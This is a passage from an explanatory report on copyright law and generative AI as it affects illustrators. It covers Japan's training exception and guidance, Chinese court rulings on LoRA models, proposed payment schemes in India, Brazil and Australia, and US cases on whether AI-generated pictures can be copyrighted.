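The exception is very broad and, unlike the British and European exceptions, doesn't require lawful access to the work. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) adds that it can cover annotating works and passing them on to third parties. A Japanese equivalent of LAION might therefore be able to share the pictures themselves with developers, not just a list of links.

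Under a proviso at the end of the article, the exception does not apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", given the kind of work, its purpose and how it is used. Most of the argument in Japan has been about these words and what counts as enjoyment.

### The 2024 guidance

In July 2023 a subcommittee of the Cultural Council, which advises the Agency for Cultural Affairs, began discussing how the law applies to generative AI. The Agency asked for comments on a draft in January 2024 and received 24,938 in three weeks, only 73 of them from organisations. The subcommittee finished its "General Understanding" on 15 March. The official text, 文化審議会's *AI と著作権に関する考え方について* (2024), states that it is not legally binding, so a judge could read the law differently.

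The summary sheet *AIと著作権に関する考え方のポイント* lists creators' complaints alongside the subcommittee's answers. Creators objected that developers trained on their work without permission and on pirated copies, and they feared that generators would produce large numbers of infringing works. The sheet doesn't separate illustrators from other creators. But in a later survey by the Freelance League of Japan, in which illustrators were the largest group, most respondents wanted either a requirement to ask permission first or a ban.

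The guidance gave them neither. According to SOFTIC, the Agency described the guidance as a more precise interpretation of existing law, and only parliament could have replaced Article 30-4 with a permission rule. The business association JANE (2024) called the draft extremely useful and urged the government to make the most of Article 30-4.

The draft changed, but it is hard to trace any change to illustrators. National Law Review's *Japan's New Draft Guidelines on AI and Copyright* (2024) reports that the subcommittee made further revisions on 29 February, after considering the comments. Ueno, a law professor who sat on the subcommittee, describes one earlier revision that helped developers. Under the December 2023 draft, a model's frequent production of the original expression of its training works could indicate a purpose of enjoyment. Ueno objected that companies might feel forced to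 prevent this, and the subcommittee changed the wording so that it must happen "remarkably" often and is still only one factor.

### Tuning a model on one artist

Suppose an illustrator in Osaka has published 40 pictures of a raccoon postman. A company copies them, along with two billion other images, to train a general image generator. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act normally allows this copying.

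The answer is different if a fan uses the same 40 pictures to fine-tune a model that draws new scenes with the postman. Under the guidance, the exception doesn't cover copying works for analysis if the person also intends the model to output all or part of the works' original expression. According to the summary sheet, fine-tuning on a single creator's works can show a purpose of enjoying the creative expression those works share. The torn ear, satchel and uniform together are probably expression of this kind, so the fan would need the illustrator's permission.

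Another fan might tune a model on the same pictures to make portraits of customers' dogs with thick outlines and pale washes. The illustrator may lose commissions to this model, but it copies only her style. The subcommittee's members disagreed about this case. The main view was that competition from pictures that share only a style does not unreasonably harm a copyright owner's interests. But the guidance records that "a certain number" of opinions held that it could, because the harm in the proviso need not be the same as the harm from an infringing copy. Ueno says this is the only passage where the subcommittee put a minority view in the main text instead of a footnote.

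Ueno sides with the majority. Copyright doesn't protect style, so it is hard to see how losing customers to an imitation of style harms an interest that copyright protects. Ueno also compares the case to software. Article 30-4 lets a programmer take apart a rival's program to learn from its unprotected algorithms, and few people would withdraw that permission just because the new program sold well. The minority could answer, as American supporters of market dilution do, that AI competes on a far larger scale. No Japanese court seems to have decided the question.

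Some Japanese scholars would give the first fan more freedom too. They argue that data analysis is never enjoyment, because Article 30-4 lists it as an example of use without enjoyment. Ueno finds the subcommittee's reading understandable, because Article 47-5 deals with analysis that leads to showing small parts of a work. It would be unnecessary if Article 30-4 already covered all data analysis.

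The guidance therefore restricts some training, but mainly according to what the person training the model intends to produce. A file named after the postman would be good evidence of that intention, but the developer of a general model can usually say that it had no interest in any particular character.

### Selling a dataset to stop the copying

An artist may also be able to use the proviso if a developer copies, without paying, a database that is prepared and sold for analysis. The subcommittee agreed unanimously that the exception does not cover such copying, which harms an existing market. Under the guidance, a developer may also infringe by getting around a website's block on AI crawlers to collect its content in bulk, if the site's past dealings suggest that its owner plans to sell the content as a training dataset.

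According to *AIと著作権に関するチェックリスト＆ガイダンス* (2024), a checklist that Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs (文化庁) published that July, rightholders can legally prevent unauthorised training by making sure that a collection including their works is on sale as a training dataset (Ueno's translation).

Ueno warns that this could mislead people, since the right belongs to the owner of the database, not to the owners of the pictures in it. The database's contents must also be creatively selected or arranged, and the developer must copy enough to reproduce that selection. If a picture library sold a carefully chosen set of 50,000 Japanese illustrations for training, it might be able to stop a developer from collecting the same set from its website. The illustrator in Osaka could not sue over her 40 pictures on this ground. If she used a robots.txt file, she would mostly be relying on developers' goodwill,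 though JANE told the Agency that many developers respect such files.

### Outputs in Japan

Japanese law is more useful to an artist once a generator has produced a picture. The picture infringes copyright if it is similar to an earlier work and depends on it. Similarity means that a viewer can directly perceive the original's essential expressive features, so a shared style is not enough. Dependence means that the maker used the earlier work rather than arriving at the same picture by chance.

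The guidance presumes dependence, the second requirement, if the model learned from the work, even if the user had never heard of it. Without this presumption, many users could have had an easy excuse, because they have never seen the picture that their output resembles. A café owner who asks for "a raccoon delivering letters" and puts the result on the menu could infringe if it closely resembles the Osaka postman. The presumption may not hold if technical safeguards prevent the model from generating the expression in its training works.

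If a work is infringed, the rightholder can ask for damages and an order to stop, and serious cases can lead to criminal penalties. Generating a picture to look at privately is usually lawful. Under Japan's guidance, Article 30-4 doesn't rule out training on pirated material, but a developer that knowingly uses it is more likely to be held responsible for infringement.

### From the forum to Sora 2

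The Agency and the economy ministry also set up a forum for creators' groups and AI companies. According to 文化庁・経済産業省's *AIと著作権に関する関係者ネットワークの総括* (2025), the forum's members included associations of cartoonists, photographers and visual artists, as well as Adobe, Google and the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

The Content Overseas Distribution Association represents publishers, animation studios and game companies. In October 2025 it wrote to OpenAI, asking it not to train on members' works without permission, after users of its video generator Sora 2 had made clips that closely resembled Japanese animation. The association argued that copying during training may infringe copyright when a model reproduces specific works in its output. It also argued that letting copyright holders opt out is inadequate because Japanese law generally requires permission in advance.

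That argument uses the model's outputs to challenge its training, and it has limited support in the guidance. If clips resembled protected characters very often, that could help show that OpenAI wanted its model to reproduce them, but it would not prove it. The claim against the clips themselves is simpler, because the characters are famous and anyone can compare them with the clips. OpenAI could also dispute whether Japanese law applies to training done abroad.

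The government has since paid more attention to disclosure. When it asked for comments on draft AI guidelines in December 2025, it received 377 in a week, 308 of them from individuals. In the Cabinet Office's summary of the comments, *「ＡＩ指針（案）」に対する意見募集の結果概要*, one commenter welcomed stronger wording on the origin of training data, which they had requested earlier. Others wanted effective measures to protect copyright, while some warned that identifying the owner of every item would hold back innovation. Such guidelines would not change Article 30-4.

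### What Chinese law requires of developers

Seven Chinese government departments issued interim measures for generative AI services in 2023. The measures require developers to use lawfully sourced data and respect others' intellectual property rights when training models.

This duty not to infringe copyright amounts to the permission rule that many artists want only if unlicensed training is infringement, which remains unsettled. China's Copyright Law lists permitted uses, but none clearly fits the training of a commercial model. Ma (2025), in *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025*, considers it difficult to call such copying fair use under the current law, though Chinese courts have sometimes allowed uses outside the list. The lawyers 叶, 赵 and 陆 (2026), in *AI 纠纷解决（二）*, think that loading works and storing them on a server for training is very likely to infringe the reproduction right.

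### Ultraman in Guangzhou and Hangzhou

The best-known Chinese rulings concern Ultraman, a giant from a Japanese science fiction series. In the Guangzhou case, the holder of the Chinese rights found that a website called Tab generated pictures of Ultraman when users typed the name. The prompt "Ultraman with long hair" produced the same figure with long hair.

In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held that Tab's operator had infringed the rights of reproduction and adaptation. The company had also neglected duties under the interim measures. According to Hogan Lovells, such a provider should give people a way to complain, warn users about infringement and label generated pictures. The court ordered the company to prevent users from generating infringing pictures and to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. The company offered the tool but had not developed the model, so the case was a poor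 test of whether training is lawful.

The defendant in Hangzhou ran a platform where users could upload pictures, tune a model with LoRA and share the resulting file. Some users had made Ultraman files, which others used to generate pictures of the character. The rightholder asked for 300,000 yuan and for the defendant to delete all Ultraman material from the platform. The defendant replied that it only supplied neutral tools and that users had uploaded everything.

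The Hangzhou Internet Court found in September 2024 that the platform had not infringed copyright directly but had helped its users to do so. The court reasoned that Ultraman is so famous that the infringement was obvious, and that the platform had displayed the files on its home page under "Recommendations" and "IP Works". The platform also earned money from memberships and rewarded users for publishing models. The judges also considered it relevant that a LoRA file reproduces a character reliably, whereas an ordinary prompt gives less predictable results. The platform began to block the material only after the rightholder sued, which showed that it could have acted earlier.

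The court awarded 30,000 yuan and ordered the platform to delete the infringing pictures and the LoRA files. Mondaq's *Landmark Ruling on AI-Generated Content and Copyright Infringement in China* reports that the court refused to order the removal of everything about Ultraman because people may lawfully use the character for study, research or private enjoyment. The rightholder appealed, partly to add a finding of unfair competition, but lost in December 2024.

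The Hangzhou judgment includes the clearest statement that Chinese courts should treat training and output differently. CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co., Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology* summarises the court's reasoning that developers inevitably need other people's works, so courts should be lenient about data collection and training and stricter about what a model produces. CMS overstates the ruling when it calls this the first Chinese judgment to treat training as fair use. The platform lost, the dispute was about its responsibility for what users shared, and Hogan Lovells reports only that fair use was possible in theory if nobody showed harm to the owner.

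### The Medusa case

A Shanghai case is the best evidence that China deals with more than outputs. A user named Li gathered pictures of Medusa, a character in the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*, and used a platform's "Train LoRA" function to make a model of her. Li then published the model for others to use.

In November 2025 the Jinshan District Court held that Li had infringed the reproduction right by copying the character's original expression while extracting the source pictures and throughout the model's training, publication and use. HLC's *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company* also reports that Li acted for commercial purposes. The court ordered Li to pay 50,000 yuan, according to OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025). A higher court upheld the ruling in 2026.

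The platform was not liable. It had warned users, provided a way to complain, removed the infringing models promptly and updated its filters.

| Court and date | Who was liable | For what | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou Internet Court, February 2024 | The operator of an image-generating website | Reproducing and adapting Ultraman | 10,000 yuan |
| Hangzhou Internet Court, September 2024 | The platform | Helping users to share infringing pictures and models | 30,000 yuan |
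| Jinshan District Court, Shanghai, November 2025 | A user, but not the platform | Copying pictures of Medusa in training and sharing the results | 50,000 yuan |

The Shanghai ruling may be consistent with the lenient approach in Hangzhou. Li picked one character and trained a model to reproduce it, which would also fall outside the exception under Japan's guidance. A company that trains a general model on billions of pictures could argue that its case is different.

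These cases help the owners of famous characters most. A platform should notice Ultraman on its own home page, but it has no reason to recognise a character by an unknown illustrator. The illustrator would usually have to find the infringing model and complain. If the platform then removed it quickly, she could probably claim only against the user. An award of a few thousand dollars might not cover the cost of finding the model.

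### The illustrators' case in Beijing

Four illustrators have sued the developers of Trik, an image generator from the social media company Xiaohongshu, in the Beijing Internet Court. They say the developers trained Trik on their pictures without consent and infringed their rights of reproduction and adaptation. Ma describes it as the first Chinese case on whether training with copyrighted works is infringement, and it could answer the question about general training. The case was still pending in Ma's 2025 guide, and no judgment seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

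In another Beijing case, an illustrator found somebody selling her artwork online and went to the police. China Daily's *Beijing court hands AI copyright violators up to 18 months in prison* reports that a court convicted four people who had used AI software to alter illustrations from the web and made more than 3,000 jigsaw puzzles, earning over 270,000 yuan. The illustrator could show the police recognisable copies on sale, whereas training happens inside a company and is much harder to prove.

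### The Supreme People's Court leaves training open

On 7 September 2026 China's highest court issued an opinion that guides lower courts in AI disputes. Judge Li Jian explained at the press conference that the opinion does not rule on whether unlicensed training infringes copyright, because views differed too much. *最高法发布重要《意见》* (孟, 2026) reports that the court also left open whether generated content can have copyright.

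*最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (安, 2026) summarises both sides' arguments, which the drafters published. Many resemble those in the American debate about human learning, the cost of licensing and competing works. Opponents of free training also said that commercial and non-commercial training may deserve different rules, and that existing Chinese law leaves no room for a free-training exception.

The court did make rules about other kinds of training. 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026) generally allows developers to train on personal information that is already lawfully public, within reasonable limits, unless the person has clearly refused. It also allows people to sue if somebody trains a model on their voice without consent and generates a recognisable imitation, but illustrators have no comparable rule for their drawings.

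The opinion is much more definite about outputs. Nobody escapes liability just because AI made the picture. Courts should consider who supplied the training data, each person's role, what precautions they took and who profited. A user infringes by generating a work substantially similar to one the user knew or should have known about, unless a defence such as fair use applies. A court in Tianjin soon relied on this rule in a case about a user who had turned a written story into an AI-generated comic drama. 北京日报's *AI漫剧一键生成，随意使用他人文字作品算不算侵权？* (2026) reports that the user agreed to delete the drama and pay compensation.

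The new rule on evidence may help artists most. A claimant has to show that a particular generator produced a picture substantially similar to her work. If the developer denies infringement, it must provide evidence about where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model works. An illustrator with one convincing output could therefore, at least in principle, force the developer to provide this evidence. The rule doesn't help an artist who has no such output and complains only that a company trained on her pictures or that a generator imitates her style.

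A court may treat free software more leniently, excusing someone who gives away code modules for AI development and openly explains their functions and safety risks, even if another person uses them to infringe. The summary refers to code, so it isn't clear whether a court would treat model weights the same way.

Lower courts can still decide the training question in the meantime. *从技術本位到利益平衡* (张 and 王, 2025) proposes that courts consider what a model is for, whether its developer prevents infringing outputs, and how far training changes the use of the works. Under that test, the developer of a research model with good filters would have a stronger case for fair use than a company that sells generated pictures to illustrators' clients.

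### Singapore and South Korea

Singapore's exception, adopted in 2021, is similar to Japan's. A contract term cannot override it, so a ban on AI training in a website's terms of use would not stop a developer. A paywall could, because the exception requires lawful access to the work. Whoever makes the copies can use them only for the analysis, so the exception doesn't protect someone who sells a picture that closely resembles one of them.

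South Korea had no specific exception for training at the start of 2026. Developers there could rely on a general fair use clause similar to the American one, so artists faced much the same uncertainty. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to label generated content, which artists in the British and German surveys wanted.

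## Could payment replace permission, as India, Brazil and Australia have considered?

Under broad copyright exceptions like Japan's and Singapore's, an illustrator can neither stop a developer from training on her pictures nor charge for it. The governments of India and Australia have considered letting developers train without asking each artist, as long as they pay. Brazil's AI bill would give artists both a right to payment and a right to refuse.

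The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), whose member organisations represent illustrators and photographers among others, opposes schemes that offer only payment, calling them "without precedent in the context of AI".

### Three ways to pay

An individual licence is a contract between a developer and a rightholder, who can set conditions or turn the offer down. Such contracts suit a stock agency with millions of pictures, but an illustrator with a few hundred would probably pay more for an hour of a lawyer's time than the licence would earn.

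With a collective licence, a society such as DACS gives permission for many artists at once and shares out the money. The licence normally covers only artists who have joined the society. An extended collective licence, which the Nordic countries have long used for some kinds of copying, also covers artists who never joined, although they can usually opt out.

A compulsory licence, by contrast, pays artists but doesn't let them refuse.

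### What developers have paid so far

Stock agencies were among the first to pay artists for training. In 2022, Shutterstock set up a contributor fund that gives photographers and illustrators a share of the income when the company licenses their pictures as training data. Shutterstock earned about $104 million from AI licensing in 2023, but contributors who compared their early payments reported receiving less than a cent per picture.

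Adobe trained the first commercial version of its image generator, Firefly, largely on pictures from its own stock library, and paid contributors a bonus in September 2023. It based the bonus on how many approved pictures each person had in the library and how many licences for them had been sold over twelve months. Contributors could not opt out of training while keeping their pictures on sale, so for those who had already signed Adobe's terms, this private arrangement worked much like a compulsory scheme.

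In Britain, the Copyright Licensing Agency announced in 2025 that it was developing a collective licence for AI training with the societies that represent writers and publishers. The nearest existing model for pictures is DACS's Payback scheme, which shares out money that schools, businesses and others pay to copy published material. Artists claim by listing the books and magazines that have carried their pictures. They would find it hard to do the same for pictures on the web, where they may not know who has reposted their work.

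The largest known payment went to authors. After a judge ruled that Anthropic could train on books but not keep a library of pirated ones, the company agreed in September 2025 to settle *Bartz* for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. That is before legal fees, and authors often have to split the money with their publishers. The settlement is a poor guide to the price of a training licence, because it compensates for piracy and gives Anthropic no permission for future training. Paying the same rate for a dataset of two billion pictures would cost $6 trillion.

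Studios can negotiate very different deals. In December 2025 Disney agreed to let people use OpenAI's Sora to make short videos of more than 200 Disney characters, and planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The announced terms included no royalty for the animators who had drawn the characters. In March 2026 OpenAI said it was closing Sora, and the deal fell through.

### What 1% of revenue would give an artist

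Suppose a company earns $300 million a year from an image generator trained on two billion pictures, and a law makes it pay 1% of that revenue to the people who made them. If every picture earns the same, an artist receives

$$P = \frac{r \times R \times n}{N}$$

where r is the royalty rate, R the company's yearly revenue, n the number of the artist's pictures in the training data and N the total number of pictures. The fund is $3 million, so each picture earns 0.15 cents. An artist with 500 pictures gets 75 cents a year, before the cost of sending it.

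Even a higher rate of 10% of revenue would give the artist only $7.50. To pay her $3,000 a year, and everyone else at the same rate, the company would need $12 billion, or 40 times its revenue.

The fund could instead pay more for pictures that matter more to users. Suppose users often ask for the styles of 2,000 well-known artists, each with 500 pictures in the data. If each of those million pictures gets 1,000 points and every other picture gets one, the total is about 3 billion points, each worth a tenth of a cent.

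| How the fund shares the money | Artist with 500 ordinary pictures | Artist with 500 heavily weighted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| Weighted by use | $0.50 | $500 |

Weighting payments by use gives a few people a noticeable sum and takes almost nothing from everyone else, whose shares would be tiny anyway. But use is hard to measure, because a diffusion model keeps no record of whose pictures helped it generate an image. Counting artists' names in prompts would miss artists whose work helped the model but whom nobody named, and artists could inflate the count by typing their own names. Adobe's count of licences sold is more reliable, but it measures demand for the original pictures, not their value in training.

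### India's single licence

In December 2025 a committee appointed by the Indian government proposed a compulsory scheme under the slogan "One Nation, One License, One Payment". Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and rightholders could not refuse. Anyone earning money from a trained model, including companies that had trained their models before the law changed, would pay a percentage of the model's worldwide revenue. A government-appointed committee would set the rate.

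A new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the money and pass it to member societies, one for each kind of work. Illustrators who belonged to no society could still register their pictures and claim a share. Small developers would owe nothing until they had a product to sell.

India's proposal has stalled. The committee had promised a second paper within two months of the first, but according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026), it still hadn't appeared in October. The Digital Creators Coalition says that the US government, creators and the technology industry all overwhelmingly opposed the scheme. The coalition opposed it too, so it may be overstating the opposition slightly, but the technology industry did object. Nasscom, which represents Indian technology companies,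 argued in February 2026 that India hadn't checked whether voluntary licensing was already working.

Indian courts have also made the scheme less urgent for developers, since a company that expects to win in court has little reason to volunteer for a royalty. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) discusses the first Indian decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright, in a case the news agency ANI brought against OpenAI. The Delhi High Court declined to block ChatGPT while the case continues. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, reports that the court thought developing such models would become uneconomic if training required licences from many sources. A single national licence would avoid that problem.

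### Brazil's bill

In December 2024, Brazil's Senate passed AI Bill 2338/2023. The bill would let research bodies, museums, libraries and some others mine works without permission for non-commercial purposes. Other developers would have to publish which protected works they had used, and rightholders could forbid the use. Commercial developers would have to pay for the works they used.

The bill sets no payment rate and creates no national body to collect payments. Artists could negotiate alone or through a society, and the payment would depend partly on the developer's size and the effect on competition. An illustrator who objected to generators could therefore stay out, which India's scheme would not allow. She would still have to find out who had used her pictures and get them to negotiate.

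Musicians and collecting societies campaigned to keep the copyright chapter in the bill, while technology companies wanted it removed or weakened. The bill also needs approval from the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee was still considering it at the end of 2025.

### Australia's change of direction

Australia has no general exception for training, although its Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had suggested one in an interim report, according to the law firm Thomson Geer. In October 2025 the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out an exception. Her department's announcement, *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, also raised the question of whether the country should create a paid collective licence for AI or rely on voluntary deals. The government repeated in April 2026 that it was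 not considering an exception, according to Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026).

By July, AI companies were offering to spend billions on Australian data centres if the law let them train on local work (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia AI copyright fight*). That month more than 7,000 people signed an open letter in the name of songwriters, photographers, visual artists and others, asking the government to uphold existing law (AdNews, 2026, *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech’s copyright violations*). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, seemed to agree, promising that no company should train on Australian art "without the artist's control" (AdNews, 2026, *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives*).

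On 15 September an independent senator, David Pocock, published confidential government slides that were hard to reconcile with the promise. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two options:

- A developer that had made deals with enough rights companies could train on any other Australian material that its owner had not protected.
- A developer would make deals with rightholders' organisations and collecting societies, whose licences would also cover people in the same industry who were not members.

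Both proposals would require artists who wanted to opt out to "digitally protect" their work. The second is a form of extended collective licence, in which societies collect the money. The first has no obvious way of paying an independent illustrator, since a developer could meet its quota by paying a newspaper group, a record company and a picture agency, and then use her pictures without paying her. A letter from rightholders' organisations, published by the News Media Alliance (2026), mentions another version, in which developers who paid into a fund would be protected from copyright claims.

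Artists' groups reacted much as they had in Britain, where ministers had dropped an opt-out plan in March. *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (Creators' Rights Alliance, 2026) reports that all 23 members of the British alliance signed a letter against an opt-out. Some artists in Albanese's Sydney constituency also raised concerns about the plan, according to *Some Grayndler Artists Question Australia's AI Copyright Options* (EconoTimes, 2026). Dean Ormston, who runs the music licensing body APRA AMCOS, wanted training in Australia to go ahead under licence: "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price."

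On 24 November a parliamentary committee recommended that the government make it "easier and fairer" for creators to be paid for AI training in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply. *AI is learning from creators’ work* (Bansal, 2026) points out that the committee didn't explain how payment would work. The recommendation also refers to large language models, so it may not help illustrators unless the government extends it to image generators. Ministers are still consulting, and draft legislation should appear in early 2027.

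| | India | Brazil | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could an artist refuse? | No | Yes | Only by protecting her work in time, under the leaked options |
| Who would pay? | Developers earning money from trained models | Commercial developers that use protected works | Developers that train in Australia |
| Who would collect? | One national body | Artists themselves or their societies | Undecided; societies under one option |
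| Status | Proposal, second paper overdue | Passed by the Senate, in the Chamber at the end of 2025 | Consultation, draft law expected in early 2027 |

### Consent

The sums in the example are so small that most artists would give up very little money by refusing, but a compulsory scheme doesn't let them refuse. Most of the British photographers surveyed didn't want to license their pictures for training, and 75 cents a year is unlikely to change their minds.

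Supporters of compulsory payment can reply that the right to refuse protects artists less than it appears to. Australian law already requires permission, but developers can train in the United States and sell the result in Australia. Information Age expects Anthropic to use its planned Queensland data centre to run its models rather than train them, unless the law changes. When a developer trains abroad, Australian artists therefore get neither payment nor control. A royalty on sales could cover models trained abroad, as India's proposal was meant to, whereas a royalty on training in Australia would give developers another reason to train elsewhere.

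Australian artists may soon test the permission rule in court. On 20 November the law firm Shine Lawyers began investigating a possible class action against developers including OpenAI, Meta and Google. Bansal notes that such a lawsuit is hard to reconcile with a payment scheme, because the artists would argue that the companies should not have used their work without consent, while the scheme would allow that use if the companies paid.

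### Bargaining power

The Digital Creators Coalition argues that rightholders can get a fair price only if they are free to refuse a deal. That is convincing for Disney or a large picture agency, but an illustrator on her own has no such leverage. She would do better in a collective negotiation if the society representing her could withhold a large share of the pictures a developer wants.

Under the leaked Australian options, a society might struggle to make that threat. If developers may use everything that artists haven't protected, the society is selling them easier access to work they could mostly use anyway. A public body could set the price instead, but artists' pay would then depend on how well they lobby that body in competition with companies that can offer a government new data centres.

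A royalty also has little to do with the harm many artists complain about. In the equal-shares example, a painter whose sales have not changed gets the same 75 cents as an illustrator who has lost her main publisher. A government that wanted to compensate artists for lost work would have to base payments on lost income, which is much harder to prove than the number of pictures in a dataset.

### The cost of finding everyone

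The best argument for a compulsory scheme is that nobody can negotiate with every owner of a picture on the web. According to the law firm Ashurst, the Productivity Commission thinks that deals for valuable collections of books, news and music are emerging, but that licensing hundreds of millions of websites is not commercially feasible. The Commission recommended monitoring licensing markets and creative incomes for three years before changing the law.

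Under a compulsory licence, developers don't need to find the owners before training, but somebody still has to find them to pay them, and lists like LAION's don't include their names. If artists must register, many will miss out because they don't know about the scheme. If the collecting body has to search for them, finding each artist will cost far more than 75 cents. It might make more sense to spend the $3 million on grants or commissions, but then most of the artists whose pictures trained the model would get nothing.

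### Artists in other countries

Training data come from all over the world, so a national scheme mostly affects foreigners. The Authors Guild's *Australia May Legalize AI Training on Your Books* (2026) warns American writers that Australia's change would apply to authors from anywhere. The same would presumably be true of pictures. A company in Sydney could then be allowed to train on a Bristol illustrator's picture because she had not protected it in a form that Australian law recognises, even though British law would require the company to ask her permission.

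Paying the illustrator in Bristol would be fair but awkward for the Australian government. If Australians made 1% of the pictures in the example, they would share $30,000 of the $3 million, and the rest would go abroad. A fund for Australians alone would be easier to defend at home, but the Digital Creators Coalition argues that it would break Australia's trade agreement with the United States, which requires equal treatment of American rightholders. Brazil's bill would pay some foreigners, but only those whose own countries offer Brazilians equivalent protection. The illustrator would probably get nothing under that rule, because Britain has no such payment scheme.

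India's royalty would apply to a developer's worldwide revenue. If ten countries each charged 1% on that basis, the developer would pay 10% of its revenue for training one model. Governments could avoid this by charging only for sales in their own country, but that would make each national fund even smaller.

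## Who owns a picture made with a generator?

Ownership of a generated picture depends on how much of it a person created, not on whether the training was lawful. A developer could pay every artist in its training data, and its customers might still own none of the pictures they generate.

The two questions overlap only when an output copies somebody else's work. If a user generates a near replica of the Bristol illustrator's fox and paints a top hat on it, the user's copyright in the hat doesn't excuse copying the fox.

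Ownership affects what artists can sell. A toy company that buys a character from an illustrator wants to stop other companies from printing it on mugs. If nobody owns the copyright, the company can't do that, so it may pay less or insist on a hand-drawn character. The illustrator can charge for her time and hand over the file, but she has no exclusive right to license. Developers' terms of service often promise users whatever rights the developer has in an output, but where the law recognises no copyright, the developer has none to pass on.

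The same gap in protection is a selling point for artists who avoid generators. Most British photographers surveyed in 2026 thought AI outputs should not have the same protection as work by people.

### A machine can't be the author

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* in the United States, naming his "Creativity Machine" as its author. The U.S. Copyright Office refused, and on 18 March 2025 a federal appeals court unanimously agreed with the Office (Bomboy, 2025, *Federal court rules artificial intelligence machines can’t claim copyright authorship*). The judges pointed out that much of the Copyright Act makes sense only if authors are human. For example, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a widow or children.

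The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). That left the ruling in place without making it a national precedent. Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine made the picture on its own, so the appeals court did not consider how much an artist who uses a generator must contribute to hold the copyright.

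### Why the Copyright Office rejects prompts

The U.S. Copyright Office gave the most detailed American answer in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), published a few months before its report on training. It concluded that prompts alone don't make the user an author, at least with the technology then generally available. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, and in the Office's view a prompt supplies the idea while the generator determines how it is expressed.

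The Office tested this by asking Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt also specified fog, soft light and highly detailed wood. Gemini produced the cat but not the wood. It also filled in what the prompt had left out, including the cat's breed and pose, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

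According to the US Copyright Office, revising a prompt hundreds of times doesn't give the user copyright in the picture, because each revision is like rolling the dice again. The work involved doesn't count either, since American copyright is based on originality rather than effort. Choosing the best result is also not enough. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, told the Office that someone who goes to a gallery looking for a picture of an elephant at sunset doesn't become a painter by finding one.

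These arguments are weaker for newer generators. Many now let a user keep most of a picture and change one part with an ordinary sentence, such as "make the scarf green". Each version then builds on the last, so the process is not much like rolling dice. The folds of the scarf still come from the model, but after 50 such changes the user may have determined much of what a viewer sees. The Office accepts that tools for regenerating a chosen area can give users control over individual elements, and says it will judge the results case by case.

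### Théâtre D'opéra Spatial

Jason Allen is challenging the Office's position in a federal court in Colorado. His picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, made with Midjourney, won a prize at the state fair in 2022. He applied to register it without mentioning AI, but the Office already knew from the publicity.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Allen made the picture. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney produced four small pictures. He asked for variations on one he liked and chose one of the results. He then enlarged it, tidied details in Photoshop and enlarged it again with another AI program.

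The Office offered to register the changes Allen had made by hand if he excluded the Midjourney image from his claim. He refused, because he wanted copyright in the whole picture. He also refused to reveal his prompts, saying it could be like explaining a magic trick. The Office therefore had only his general description of them, which mentioned details such as the type of scene, the colours and the composition.

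Allen says the refusal has cost him money. In his complaint, he says people have copied the picture and "crushed" his ability to earn from it (IPWatchdog's *Author of AI-Generated Work Rejected by Copyright Office Says Lack of Protection* (2024)). In August 2025 he asked the judge to overturn the refusal, arguing that nobody could call a prize-winning picture "garden variety" (IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025)). The Office answered that it had never called the picture uncreative; the dispute is about who created it.

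Allen also compares Midjourney to a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. This is probably his best argument, because a photographer doesn't draw anything either. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had chosen the pose, costume, background and light. The Office replies that Allen made no comparable choices, since he does not claim to have specified the number of people, their dresses or where the light falls. But street photographers often have little control over what they capture, and they still get some protection. The Office answers that their copyright covers only what they contributed, such as the angle and exposure, not a church in the background. A court applying that approach to Allen would have to identify what he contributed to the Midjourney image, which is hard without seeing his prompts.

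No ruling seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The judge might not decide whether prompts can ever be enough for copyright. He is reviewing whether the Office acted reasonably on the information it had, and he could uphold the refusal just because Allen would not exclude the Midjourney image. The Office also says the case doesn't concern newer models that let users edit a picture in plain English.

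### What an artist can register

The Office has registered thousands of works made partly with AI, up from hundreds at the start of 2025. Applicants must disclose generated material that makes up more than a trivial part of the work, and the registration covers only what a person contributed.

The best-known example is *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic by Kris Kashtanova illustrated with Midjourney. In February 2023 the US Copyright Office limited its registration to Kashtanova's text and to the selection and arrangement of the words and pictures. Under American copyright, another publisher could use one of the pictures alone but could not reprint the comic. Kashtanova had retouched the heroine's mouth in one picture, but the Office thought the change too slight to protect.

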